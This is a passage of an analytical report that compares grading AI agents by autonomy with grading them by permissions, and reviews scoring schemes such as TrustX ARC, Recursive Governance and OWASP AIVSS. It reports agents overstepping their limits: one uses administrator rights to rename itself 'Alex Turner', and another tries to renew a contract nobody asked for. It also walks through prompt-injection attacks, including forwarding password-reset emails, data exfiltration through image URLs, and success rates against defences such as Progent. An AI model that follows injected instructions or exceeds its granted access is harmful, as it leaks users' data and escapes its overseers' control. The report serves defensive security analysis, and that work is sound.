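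A person reading along might have used it. This is probably the best empirical support for the idea that supervision prevents failures, but it is indirect. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so they could not compare failure rates with and without a person involved. Most of the tasks were research questions, where failure meant a wrong answer rather than harm to anyone.

If errors tend to start early, the timing of human involvement may matter as much as the amount. A level 3 user reviews the plan and the sources, while a level 4 user may see nothing until the agent wants to publish the report. By then the agent could have made the mistake fifty steps earlier, and its request for approval might look reasonable. The difference in risk between levels 3 and 4 could therefore be larger than between levels 4 and 5.

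Speed makes it harder to catch mistakes in time. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises a warning that agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before failures cause harm. Knight Capital's trading software lost nearly $10 million a minute, so if a supervisor had taken ten minutes to turn it off, the firm would have lost almost $100 million in that time. An approval gate avoids this problem by making the software wait for a person's approval before it acts.

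People may also supervise less carefully when nobody is clearly responsible. Chan (2023) insists in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from humans. But several companies may share that responsibility. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes business agents built on platforms such as HubSpot's, whose providers can't anticipate every use and whose customers can't inspect the underlying model. The provider and the customer could each assume that the other is checking. Unclear responsibility is a weaker reason to grade by autonomy, because it depends on how companies build and sell agents as well as on how independently the agents act.

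### The argument against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) conclude that risks to people increase as users hand over more control. They collected claims about agents from research, product marketing, surveys and news, and sorted them under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. For each value, they judged how more autonomy would change the benefits and risks. Efficiency could improve or suffer, for example, while privacy, safety and security risks would grow. They found no clear benefit that would justify giving up human control altogether.

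One of their safety arguments is that steps that each look harmless can combine into something harmful, which a guardrail designed for individual steps may not prevent. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

The false alarm shows that a human check can be extremely valuable, but this one was valuable because of the stakes as well as the computers' independence. The 14 judgements are the researchers' own assessments of what could go wrong, not measurements of how often agents at each level cause harm.

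Mitchell and colleagues' definition of full autonomy complicates the argument further. They grade agents by how much of a program the model controls, and at the top level the model writes and runs new code. But permission to run code is different from freedom from supervision. Among the applications that Cihon and colleagues scored, GPT-Academic always consults its user but can run arbitrary code. It could count as fully autonomous under this definition but would have low autonomy under one based on the user's role. Some of the dangers Mitchell and colleagues describe also depend directly on permissions, since an agent can drain a bank account only if someone has connected it to one.

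Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but think it may be justified in a closed environment, or where a user's involvement would make the results worse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept full autonomy only if the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited, and it is robustly aligned, meaning it reliably does what people want. These exceptions make sense, but applying the ones about containment requires knowing what the agent can reach as well as its autonomy level.

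### One scale for many products

A product can also move between levels from one task to the next. Staufer and colleagues applied the five user roles to 30 widely used agents and found that most covered a range. ChatGPT could be at level 1 in an ordinary chat and at levels 3 to 5 when doing "deep research". HubSpot's agents were at levels 1 to 3 while a customer was designing them, but level 5 once they ran automatically in response to events such as a database change.

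This is a good objection to putting one autonomy label on a product. It is less of a problem for predicting incidents, because researchers can grade each task or deployment separately. To do so, they would need to know which mode the agent was in at the time, which they can't infer from the product's name.

The objection about stakes is harder to answer. HubSpot's agents and Perplexity's web browser Comet can both operate at level 5. HubSpot's agents work mostly with a company's internal databases and tools, which limits their effects on outsiders. Comet acts on the open web, where security researchers found it vulnerable to prompt injection. As *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* explains, whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it.

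The index also allows a very rough test of whether more autonomous products have more security problems. Staufer and colleagues list known incidents or reported security concerns for 2 of the 5 browser agents, 3 of the 12 chat agents and 3 of the 13 business agents. Browser agents, which generally have high autonomy, have the highest share, but business agents have the lowest, even though many of them run at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. With so few products and no data on how much people used them, this is hardly evidence either way.

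A defender of autonomy levels can reply that a crude grade is useful if it applies to every agent. The agents in the index edit customer records, run terminal commands and click through websites, so their permissions are hard to put on a common scale. The user's role is easier to compare. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the same five levels.

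Supervision can also catch unforeseen uses of a permitted tool. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

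Someone reviewing the agent's permissions beforehand might have worried about an administrator deleting accounts, but probably not about the renaming. A person watching the run could have stepped in without predicting it. Least privilege would also have prevented the renaming, since the agent didn't need administrator rights to send a message, but it would not have stopped the agent from asking the wrong person and waiting.

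## The case for grading agents by their permissions

Least privilege would have prevented the agent from renaming itself "Alex Turner" even if nobody had foreseen the danger. Grading agents by their permissions is attractive mainly for this reason. It is often easier to list the worst things an agent could do than to estimate how likely it is to do them.

### Why security engineers limit programs

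Security engineers took this approach long before AI agents existed. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for controlling access to data. One was least privilege, which limits the damage from an accident or error because a program can misuse only the access it has. In one of the paper's examples, an airline clerk can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, but can't print the full passenger list. The restriction works equally well whether the clerk is careless, dishonest or fooled by a caller.

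Saltzer and Schroeder explained that security is a negative requirement, because a secure system has to prevent every unauthorised use. Proving that a system is secure therefore requires anticipating every threat. By then, testers had tried to break into many general-purpose computers and had found a way into all of them. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it very difficult to estimate how long an attacker would take to find a flaw. Even when engineers can't say how often a system will fail, they can still limit the damage from each failure.

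AI agents are even harder to predict, because the same request can lead to different actions on different runs, and an attacker can word a malicious instruction in endless ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP, a non-profit security foundation, tells designers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions. Designers should therefore restrict what the model can do and what its outputs can reach.

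Another of the 1975 principles is to deny access by default and list what is allowed. If a company omits a tool the agent needs, the agent fails at its job and somebody complains. If the company instead lists what is forbidden and omits a dangerous tool, nothing looks wrong until the agent misuses it. A list of what is allowed is also much easier to grade, because it should include everything the agent can do.

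### OWASP's three causes of excessive agency

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a vulnerability that lets an application take damaging actions when its model produces unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever caused the output. OWASP traces the vulnerability to three causes:

- **Excessive functionality.** The agent has functions it doesn't need. A developer wants it to read documents, for example, but picks a plug-in that can also change and delete them.
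- **Excessive permissions.** The agent's account has rights it doesn't need in other systems. A tool for reading a database might log in with an account that can also alter and delete records.
- **Excessive autonomy.** The agent takes high-impact actions without an independent check, such as deleting a user's documents without asking.

OWASP illustrates all three with an assistant that summarises someone's email through a plug-in that can also send messages. An attacker emails the user hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them, searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a plug-in that only reads mail, connecting to the email service with read-only access, or making the user press "send" on every message.

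This report counts both functionality and permissions as permissions because both affect what an agent can do. But one can be restricted without the other. If the "send" function is removed from the plug-in, the assistant's account can still send mail, and another tool might be able to use it. Read-only access at the email service would also stop other tools from sending mail through that account.

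OWASP moved excessive agency from sixth place to third in its 2026 list of the top risks for applications built on language models. It says it tested expert opinion for this edition against thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). In the same announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, says expert opinion matches the incident record most clearly on excessive agency. This is some evidence that the problem is common, but it can't show whether permissions matter more than autonomy, because excessive agency includes both.

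### What a permission grade has to cover

A permission grade has to combine several different things. Suppose the online shop from earlier now has an agent that answers customers' complaints and pays refunds.

The simplest way to grade permissions is to separate reading from writing, but reading can also do harm. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, points out that a disclosure can't always be undone. A scale that puts every read-only agent at the bottom would give the same grade to an agent that reads a shop's opening hours and one that reads its customers' home addresses.

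The grade therefore has a separate part for what the agent's credentials let it access. The shop could let the agent see only the orders of the customer it is talking to, or give it a staff account that can open every customer's orders. In a similar example from OWASP, an agent that recommends products might need to read the products table but shouldn't be able to read any other table or change anything. The database should enforce this through the account's permissions.

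Reversibility depends on the systems around the agent as well as on the action. If the shop backs up its database every hour, deleting an order loses at most an hour of data, but without backups the same command could lose everything. Store credit is fairly easy to cancel before a customer spends it, while cryptocurrency payments are much harder to get back. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* notes that payment tools for agents include many cryptocurrency tools whose transactions may be irreversible.

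OpenAI suggests finding out which effects could last by asking for an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can do before it needs another independent decision. This is useful, but the answer depends partly on autonomy, since an approval gate is one way to require that decision.

Contact with outsiders creates risk in both directions. The refund agent reads messages from strangers, who may try to manipulate it, and sends replies, which can reveal information or make promises on the shop's behalf. An agent that works only with the shop's own files has neither problem, as long as nobody outside the shop can add text to those files.

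### What a spending cap can guarantee

Spending authority is the easiest part of a permission grade to measure. Suppose the shop's payment provider rejects any refund above $50 and stops all the agent's refunds once they reach $1,000 in a day. If the agent makes *n* wrongful refunds in a day, the direct loss is at most:

min($50 × *n*, $1,000)

The agent would reach the limit after 20 full-sized refunds. The limit is the same whether the agent asks permission for each refund, works alone all night, or an attacker has taken it over completely. Without a cap, even a reviewer who catches 99% of wrongful refunds can't guarantee such a limit, because a refund the reviewer misses could be for $40,000.

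But two agents with these caps might lose very different amounts, one $5 a day and the other $900, depending on how well their models work, who attacks them and who checks their decisions. Knowing the cap would help the shop set aside enough money for a bad day, but not predict how often bad days will happen.

A shop that lets an agent move at most $1,000 a day could still lose $30,000 if nobody notices a problem for 30 days. If it runs ten copies of the agent, each with its own cap, it could lose $10,000 a day. The cap needs to apply to the whole system, including any other way the agent can move money, and someone still has to watch the totals.

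A spending cap doesn't prevent harm that involves no payment. The agent could email the shop's customer list to a stranger without spending anything. It could also wrongly refuse refunds to hundreds of people, which would keep its spending low.

Even a permitted payment can be a mistake. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices, finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to expire, and tries to renew it so that it can continue working. The supplier and price may be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. A dollar limit can't prevent this, because the permissions would have to take account of the task.

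### Permissions that are dangerous together

Some of the worst risks come from combinations of permissions, and adding up points for each permission would miss them. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three properties that allow data theft when one agent has them all: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out.

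The attack works because a model receives its user's request and the content it reads as one stream of text, and can't reliably distinguish which instructions it should follow. Willison's example is an email asking an assistant to forward its user's password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete them. The theft fails if the assistant can't read private mail, because it then has no access to the reset messages. It also fails if the assistant never sees strangers' messages, because the attacker can't reach it this way, or if it can't send anything, because it then can't forward the messages.

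Willison lists attacks that exploit this combination in more than a dozen products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, where researchers found the flaw known as EchoLeak. GitHub's official connector had all three properties by itself. It could read public reports that anyone could file about a piece of software, open private code, and propose changes that would make the code visible to others. An agent can also send data out in less obvious ways than email, such as by putting stolen information into the web address of an image it loads.

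This kind of theft goes from essentially impossible to possible when an agent with any two of the properties gains the third. Scoring one point for each property would understate that change, because the score would rise only by half, from 2 to 3. Giving an agent an email tool could therefore be harmless or extremely dangerous depending on what else the agent has, so nobody can grade the tool by itself.

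Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's, because it includes changing data as well as sending it. Meta says an agent that needs all three shouldn't work autonomously and needs human approval or some other reliable check. An email assistant could follow the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders, working in a test environment without private data, or emailing untrusted recipients only after a person has checked the draft.

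Meta's rule is a good way to use permissions to decide when supervision is necessary, but it mainly protects against attackers. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change parts of a company's live systems but reads only trusted data. This agent satisfies the rule but could still delete something important by mistake. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or replace least privilege.

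### Changing permissions with the task

One problem with fixed permissions is that an agent may need to send email for one task but not for the next. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe a system that gives an agent a new set of permissions for each task. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

At first the agent can only search for that email. The tasks on the list are to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. A language model separate from the one running the task proposes rules that let the agent read email, look up the account and post to Slack. These are new permissions, so they need approval. Once the agent finds the account name, the model proposes a rule that allows posts only to that account. This narrows the agent's permissions, so Progent applies it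 automatically.

One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The agent tries to do so, but no rule allows that, so Progent blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with its task. The agent then posts the summary.

The language model can write bad rules, especially if it has read hostile text, so the system doesn't trust its description of what they do. If *A(P)* is the set of tool calls that the old rules *P* allow, new rules *P′* count as a narrowing only if:

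*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

The new rules can't allow any call that the old ones would have blocked. An SMT solver, a program that tests logical formulas, checks this without using a language model. An attacker who fools the model that writes the rules therefore can't give the agent new permissions without someone or something approving them.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, on two sets of simulated tasks containing prompt injections. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel and office work, and 70.3% on ASB. Progent reduced these rates to 1.0% and 3.9%, and the agents still did their assigned tasks about as well.

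In these tests, the system automatically approved every request for new permissions, to imitate a careless user, so the low figures depend on the language model writing sensible rules, not on the solver's guarantee. When Shi and colleagues kept the first set of rules throughout, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.5% of the time. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded, though a participant in a security experiment is probably more alert than the average office worker.

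An autonomy control can work better when it depends on permissions. The user is asked to approve only changes that would let the agent do something it couldn't do before, so routine actions go ahead without interruption. On AgentDojo, only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a review of defences for AI systems, warns that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile text could cause an update to loosen those rules. The approval step prevents this only if the person approving the update notices the problem. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses the permissions a task needs, such as a web page that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product.

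Permissions alone may not predict how often agents fail. In the same experiments, attacks in AgentDojo without Progent succeeded 39.9% of the time against GPT-4o but only 6.8% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Both agents had the same tools, so they would have had the same permission grade, yet attacks succeeded almost six times as often against GPT-4o.

### What tools people give to agents

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides the closest thing so far to exposure data on agents' permissions. It covers 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected them from public connectors that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common standard for connecting agents to tools.

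Stein argues that a model's tendency to misbehave becomes harmful only if the model has tools that let it act. The study therefore sorts tools into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something outside the agent.

| Type of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Searching for event tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
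| Reasoning | Working through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Sending cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the period. The number of connectors that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. If permissions predict harm, the potential for harm has grown quickly, although Stein did not measure incidents.

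The study also suggests that people can grade permissions fairly consistently. Stein used a language model to sort the tools and asked 14 experts to check samples. Their agreement on the three types was about 0.7, compared with 0.30 for Cihon and colleagues' raters, who graded agents' actions from code. Stein's experts had an easier task, because deciding whether a tool changes anything is simpler than judging how much an agent could do with it.

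The download figures are much less certain than the number of tools. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 connectors to download records, and a download doesn't show that an agent used the tool. Developers who set up a fresh computer for each test may download the same connector many times. People who use a connector built into a chatbot don't appear in the figures. Stein thinks the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

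Downloads are also counted by connector, and Stein assumes that each download represents one use of every tool in that connector. A connector with one tool for reading files and nine for editing them would count as 90% action, even if agents only used it to read. The rise from 27% to 65% therefore shows that developers increasingly install connectors that can change things, but the share of agents' tool use that is action may not be 65%.

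"Action" is also a broad category, covering both editing a document and steering a drone. Stein estimated the stakes by matching tools to occupations and using a survey that asked American workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employers. Most action tools matched medium-stakes jobs, with finance the main exception. But a tool matched to a high-stakes job may do one of the job's safer tasks, such as processing medical images instead of authorising prescriptions. Stein suggests future studies could also classify actions by how reversible they are.

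### When a list of tools says very little

A list of tools is much less informative if one of them is a command line or a web browser. The risk of a tool that sends cryptocurrency is obvious, but an agent can use a browser to read the news, buy a car or download malware. General-purpose tools like these were 14% of the tools in Stein's study but 45% of downloads, and their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50% over the period. Stein expects tool lists to become less informative if this continues, or if agents start building their own tools as they need them.

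OWASP advises avoiding open-ended tools where possible. A developer whose agent needs to save its output could give it a tool that only writes files, instead of a command line that can run anything. This restriction is sensible for a refund agent, but it wouldn't work for a coding agent, which may need to run commands that nobody anticipated.

For those agents, the grade has to depend on the limits placed on each tool. A browser in an isolated environment with no saved logins can do far less than one signed in to the user's bank, although both appear on the list as "browser". A command line with no network access can't send data to strangers, but OpenAI warns that one with unrestricted access can bypass other controls. These limits are harder to check from outside than a list of tools, and Progent's rules don't yet cover tools that work by clicking on a screen.

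Strict permissions can also make an agent much less useful. The refund agent would have to pass every $70 complaint to a person, even when the case was obvious. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a cruder defence that chooses a set of tools at the start of each task and removes the rest. The cruder defence made the agent worse at its real work and still let more attacks through than Progent did, because it could only allow a tool for every purpose or block it completely. More precise permissions preserve more of the agent's usefulness, but someone has to write or check them.

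If the limits are too annoying, people may stop using the system. OpenAI warns that strict controls can push staff towards tools with less oversight. A company's official agent would then have an excellent grade while much of the work happened in those other tools. Meta admits that its rule doesn't fit some popular uses well, such as agents that run in the background, because stopping them for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

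The most serious problem for a permission grade is that an agent may be able to reach more than its settings suggest. Agents sometimes ignore stated limits, but even enforced limits can have gaps. Saltzer and Schroeder asked how to find out whether a particular user could open a certain file. Checking the user's current access isn't enough, because the user might be able to change the list of people who have access, or change who controls that list, and so on.

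The refund agent could have the same kind of hidden access. Its account might be unable to pay out more than $1,000 a day but able to edit that limit. It might also be able to change customers' bank details, so that a different system with no limit sends their money to the wrong place.

Permissions can also change after someone has graded them. OpenAI notes that an update can give a read-only connector the ability to write, and recommends blocking the new function until somebody has reviewed it. It also recommends testing both a control and the ways around it. The shop would need to try moving more than $1,000 in a day by every route the agent's credentials allow, and repeat the test whenever a connector changes.

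## Schemes that score autonomy and permissions together

Autonomy levels and permissions each leave out something important, so several researchers and security organisations have proposed schemes that grade both. Some schemes report the two grades side by side, while others combine them into one score, which requires deciding how much each should count.

### Profiles with several dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose autonomy scale runs from A.0 to A.5, also grade agents on efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is how much an agent can affect its surroundings. Goal complexity runs from pursuing one simple goal to setting new goals, and it matters because people find it harder to check work that involves long plans and trade-offs. Generality is the range of tasks an agent can do, and a very general agent may cause problems in fields where nobody planned to use it.

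Systems with the same autonomy level can have different profiles. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model with tools such as browser control, are both at A.3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo is at E.1 for efficacy because it can affect only a game, while Claude is at E.3.

Efficacy is the closest of the four dimensions to permissions. It depends on how much impact an agent can have, and on whether it acts in a simulation, through people who use its output, or directly on the physical world. An agent with a minor impact gets E.1, E.2 or E.3 in those settings respectively, and each step up in impact adds one. Complete control of a simulation therefore gets the same grade as a minor effect on the physical world, which is hard to defend. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set these values by judgement, call them heuristics, and say the weights may need adjusting.

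Software agents don't fit this grid very well. An agent that pays refunds by itself doesn't act in a simulation, through people, or on physical objects. An agent that can only observe gets E.0, no matter how private the data it reads.

The profile also doesn't rank AlphaGo (A.3, E.1) against the original ChatGPT (A.2, E.2) by risk. This avoids an arbitrary ranking, but a company with fifty agents and one security team needs to know which to look at first.

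### Reading alone and writing with approval

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sorts agents into four "scopes" on a single scale. Scope 1 agents only read data and follow fixed steps, Scope 2 agents need approval for every action, Scope 3 agents work alone once a person has started them, and Scope 4 agents start work by themselves. Huang (2025) objects that AWS confuses read and write access with independence, in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an article for the industry body Cloud Security Alliance. The scale has no obvious place for an agent that only reads data but runs all day without supervision, or for one that can change records but needs approval each time.

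Huang's alternative is a grid that classifies agents by access (read-only, write-only, or both) and independence (low, medium, or high). For example, a fraud-detection agent might search payment records day and night and start its own investigations, but be unable to block a payment. Its main danger is leaking or misusing a huge amount of private data. The main danger of an agent that can make changes only with approval is that someone approves a harmful change.

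The grid is a clear improvement, but Huang then turns it into a score by numbering each side from 1 to 3 and multiplying. The fraud agent gets 1 × 3 = 3, and a write-only agent that needs approval gets 2 × 1 = 2. These scores call for enhanced monitoring of the fraud agent but only standard controls for the write-only agent. Yet Huang writes that the fraud agent's read-only access makes it "inherently lower risk". Adding the numbers would still rank the fraud agent higher, 4 to 3, so write access would have to count for more for the scores to match that description. Huang chose the numbers by judgement and doesn't test them against incidents.

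### How TrustX ARC assigns a tier

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* combines Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels with twelve risk dimensions, each scored from 1 to 3. The table applies the framework to two agents at the online shop, using illustrative scores. The first is a fraud monitor like Huang's. The second pays refunds through an outside payment provider, but only after an employee approves each one.

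| Dimension | What a score of 3 means | Fraud monitor | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 3 | 1 |
| Decision scope | Decisions for the whole organisation | 2 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops | 2 | 1 |
| Action authority | Can carry out transactions | 1 | 3 |
| System reach | Outside systems | 2 | 3 |
| Blast radius | Whole organisation or the public | 3 | 3 |
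| Persistence | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading effects | 1 | 3 |
| Control authority | Directs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or most valuable data | 3 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Can combine data to infer more | 3 | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Several tools or outside routes | 1 | 2 |
| **Average** | | **2.00** | **1.92** |

Both agents are in Tier 3, the highest, because a single score of 3 puts an agent there, as does autonomy level 5. An agent is in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and in Tier 1 if every score is 1.

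ARC's designers say the average helps to separate Tier 1 from Tier 2, but it can't. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or more, which already rules out Tier 1. Apart from the autonomy level, the rule is therefore just:

tier = highest of the twelve scores

A good reason to use the highest score is that an average can hide one serious hazard. ARC's example is a system that only gives advice but reads regulated medical or financial data. Its average score is 1.42, but it still goes into Tier 3.

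The tier can't show how autonomy and permissions interact. If the shop let the refund agent pay without approval, the agent's autonomy score would rise from 1 to 3, but it would stay in Tier 3. Of the seven typical agents that ARC's designers profile, four are in Tier 3 and none is in Tier 1. Even a coding tool that only suggests how to finish a line is in Tier 2, because it remembers the session and may see internal code.

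The profiles also show how much the scores depend on the assessor. One profiled agent makes purchases and payments but gets 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. The rubric gives 3 for carrying out transactions, which would move the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3. If ARC's designers can depart from their own rubric, other users probably will too. The designers admit that scoring is subjective. They drew the dimensions from existing governance frameworks and report no attempt to fit the scores or cut-offs to incidents.

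### The Recursive Governance score

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for banks and other financial firms that gives autonomy far more influence:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the greatest harm a wrong output could cause, from 1 to 10. A is the degree of autonomy, from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. T is a weighted count of the agent's tools. A tool that reads internal data counts as 0.5, one that reads outside data as 1, one that makes reversible changes as 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes as 5. T can't go above 20, so the highest possible R is 38.

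Suppose the fraud monitor has an impact of 5, because people act on its findings, and six tools that read internal data. The refund agent has an impact of 8 and four tools: one makes irreversible payments, one drafts replies, and two look up orders.

- **Fraud monitor:** 0.6 × (5 × 5) + 0.4 × 3 = 16.2
- **Refund agent:** 0.6 × (8 × 1) + 0.4 × 8.5 = 8.2

Scores below 15.2 are in the lowest tier and scores of 28.5 or more are in the highest, so the monitor is in the middle tier and the refund agent in the lowest. Without the approval gate the refund agent would score 27.4, just short of the highest tier.

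The formula assumes that approval prevents most of the harm. An agent at A = 1 can't score more than 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, so it stays in the lowest tier even if it can wire any amount of money. Leaving the tool term aside, the formula treats an unsupervised agent as five times as risky as one that needs approval for everything. That would be right if reviewers stopped 80% of the harm. If they stopped only 20%, the unsupervised agent should count as 1.25 times as risky.

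Narayanan and Nagaraj capped the tool count, T, after considering a simpler score of I × A plus an uncapped T. In their simulated inventory of 17 agents, a document indexer with 60 read-only tools would score 32 on the simpler version and outrank three mid-tier agents, including one that values collateral. With the cap and the weights, it scores 9.2 and falls below all three. But the cap also means that 40 tools for reading internal data count the same as four tools for irreversible transactions, since both reach 20.

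Impact (I) and autonomy (A) also overlap. The description of the highest impact score includes a lack of human confirmation, so a missing approval gate can raise both I and A.

Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the weights and limits themselves. They say anyone using the scheme in a real deployment would need to calibrate the cap on T against operational data. Their simulation contains no real incidents, so it can't be used to calibrate the cap.

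The scheme does account for dependencies between agents, which scoring one agent at a time would miss. It maps which agents use each other's output, and if one fails its safety tests, the software blocks every agent that depends on it. In the simulation, when an agent that executes trades failed, the software blocked six others, including a low-risk report formatter. The agents' risk scores don't affect which ones the software blocks.

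### OWASP's score for security flaws

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) rates a security flaw in an agent, not the agent as a whole. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and the security company Spektion still gave that as the version number in mid-2026. AIVSS starts with the flaw's score under CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws, and adds an "uplift":

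uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They include autonomy, tools, memory and coordination with other agents. M depends on whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, and is usually 0.97. The assessor then multiplies the total by 1 if defences are weak, 0.83 if partial, or 0.67 if strong.

Autonomy and tools each supply a tenth of F, so changing a fully autonomous agent into one that needs approval for everything lowers the score by at most one point out of ten, compared with the more than threefold drop for the refund agent under Recursive Governance. Strong defences have a much larger effect because they multiply the score by 0.67. A flaw with strong defences can score at most 6.7, which is below the "High" band that starts at 7. OWASP says the framework's designers chose 0.67 by consensus and that the figure is provisional until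 organisations report how well their defences work.

### Adding, multiplying and the data needed to choose

These schemes combine their grades in different ways, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a company rates autonomy and permissions from 1 to 5. Its fraud monitor gets 5 for autonomy and 1 for permissions. Its refund agent, which pays automatically unless someone objects in time, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for permissions. Adding the grades ranks the fraud monitor higher, 6 to 5, but multiplying them ranks the refund agent higher, 6 to 5.

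| Agent | Autonomy + permissions | Autonomy × permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud monitor | 6 | 5 |
| Refund agent | 5 | 6 |

Adding the autonomy and permission ratings assumes that an extra level of autonomy adds the same danger whatever the agent can reach, while multiplying them assumes that it adds more danger when the agent has more permissions. Expected harm is the probability of harm times its size, but this doesn't by itself justify multiplying the ratings, because a rating of 4 need not mean twice as much danger as a rating of 2. If each step on one scale meant a tenfold increase in the chance of harm, and each step on the other meant a tenfold increase in its size, adding the ratings would give the same ranking as multiplying the actual chances and losses.

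Incident rates could show whether the effects of autonomy and permissions add or multiply. Suppose agents with few permissions have 1 incident per 10,000 tasks when a person approves every action and 3 when nobody does, while agents with many permissions have 4 when a person approves every action. Agents with many permissions and no approval should then have 6 incidents per 10,000 tasks if the effects add, or 12 if they multiply. Nobody has published rates for these four groups, partly because incident records include so little information about agents' permissions.

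The schemes rank agents most reliably when one agent has both more autonomy and more permissions than another. Adding and multiplying the scores then give the same order, but most people could work out that order without a formula. The fraud monitor and the refund agent are harder to compare, and their order depends on the weights chosen.

### Whether uncalibrated scores are useful

Reavis (2026), who runs the Cloud Security Alliance, makes a more modest case for these frameworks in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*. Reavis thinks most organisations using agents have no formal way to classify autonomy and instead decide case by case. The Alliance's own risk assessment scores four factors: how critical the system is, its autonomy, its access permissions, and how far damage could spread. Reavis argues that clearly defined levels would make the autonomy rating more consistent than one based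 on an assessor's general impression. Comparing levels with capabilities would also lead people to ask questions they might otherwise skip, such as whether any agent should move money with minimal supervision.

This is a good argument for using the frameworks as checklists. An assessor who works through ARC's table has to ask whether anyone can reverse the refund agent's payments, and the answer is useful even if the tier isn't. The consistency argument is plausible but needs testing. ARC, for example, gives no figures on how often two assessors agree.

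The objection to such scores is that they look like measurements. OWASP itself warns against averaging AIVSS scores and tells users to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are "Critical". But it also says the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 is meaningful, because the first is "Medium" and the second is "High".

A half-point change in one factor is enough to move one of OWASP's examples across that line. In the example, an attacker gradually persuades an online assistant to give inaccurate answers, and the flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1. OWASP gives the assistant 1.0 for self-modification because the attack changes its goal, and the final score is 7.1, or "High". But the rubric reserves 1.0 for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code, and gives 0.5 to those that can change only their own instructions or settings. With 0.5, the final score would be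 6.7, or "Medium".

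## What catalogues of agent incidents can and cannot show

Several groups have collected hundreds of reports of agents going wrong. These reports are good evidence that certain failures happen, but they can't yet show whether autonomy or permissions predicts them better. That comparison would help a company decide how much each grade should count. If supervised agents with broad permissions did more damage than unsupervised agents with narrow ones, for example, the company would know to give permissions more weight.

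### The Agent Incident Registry

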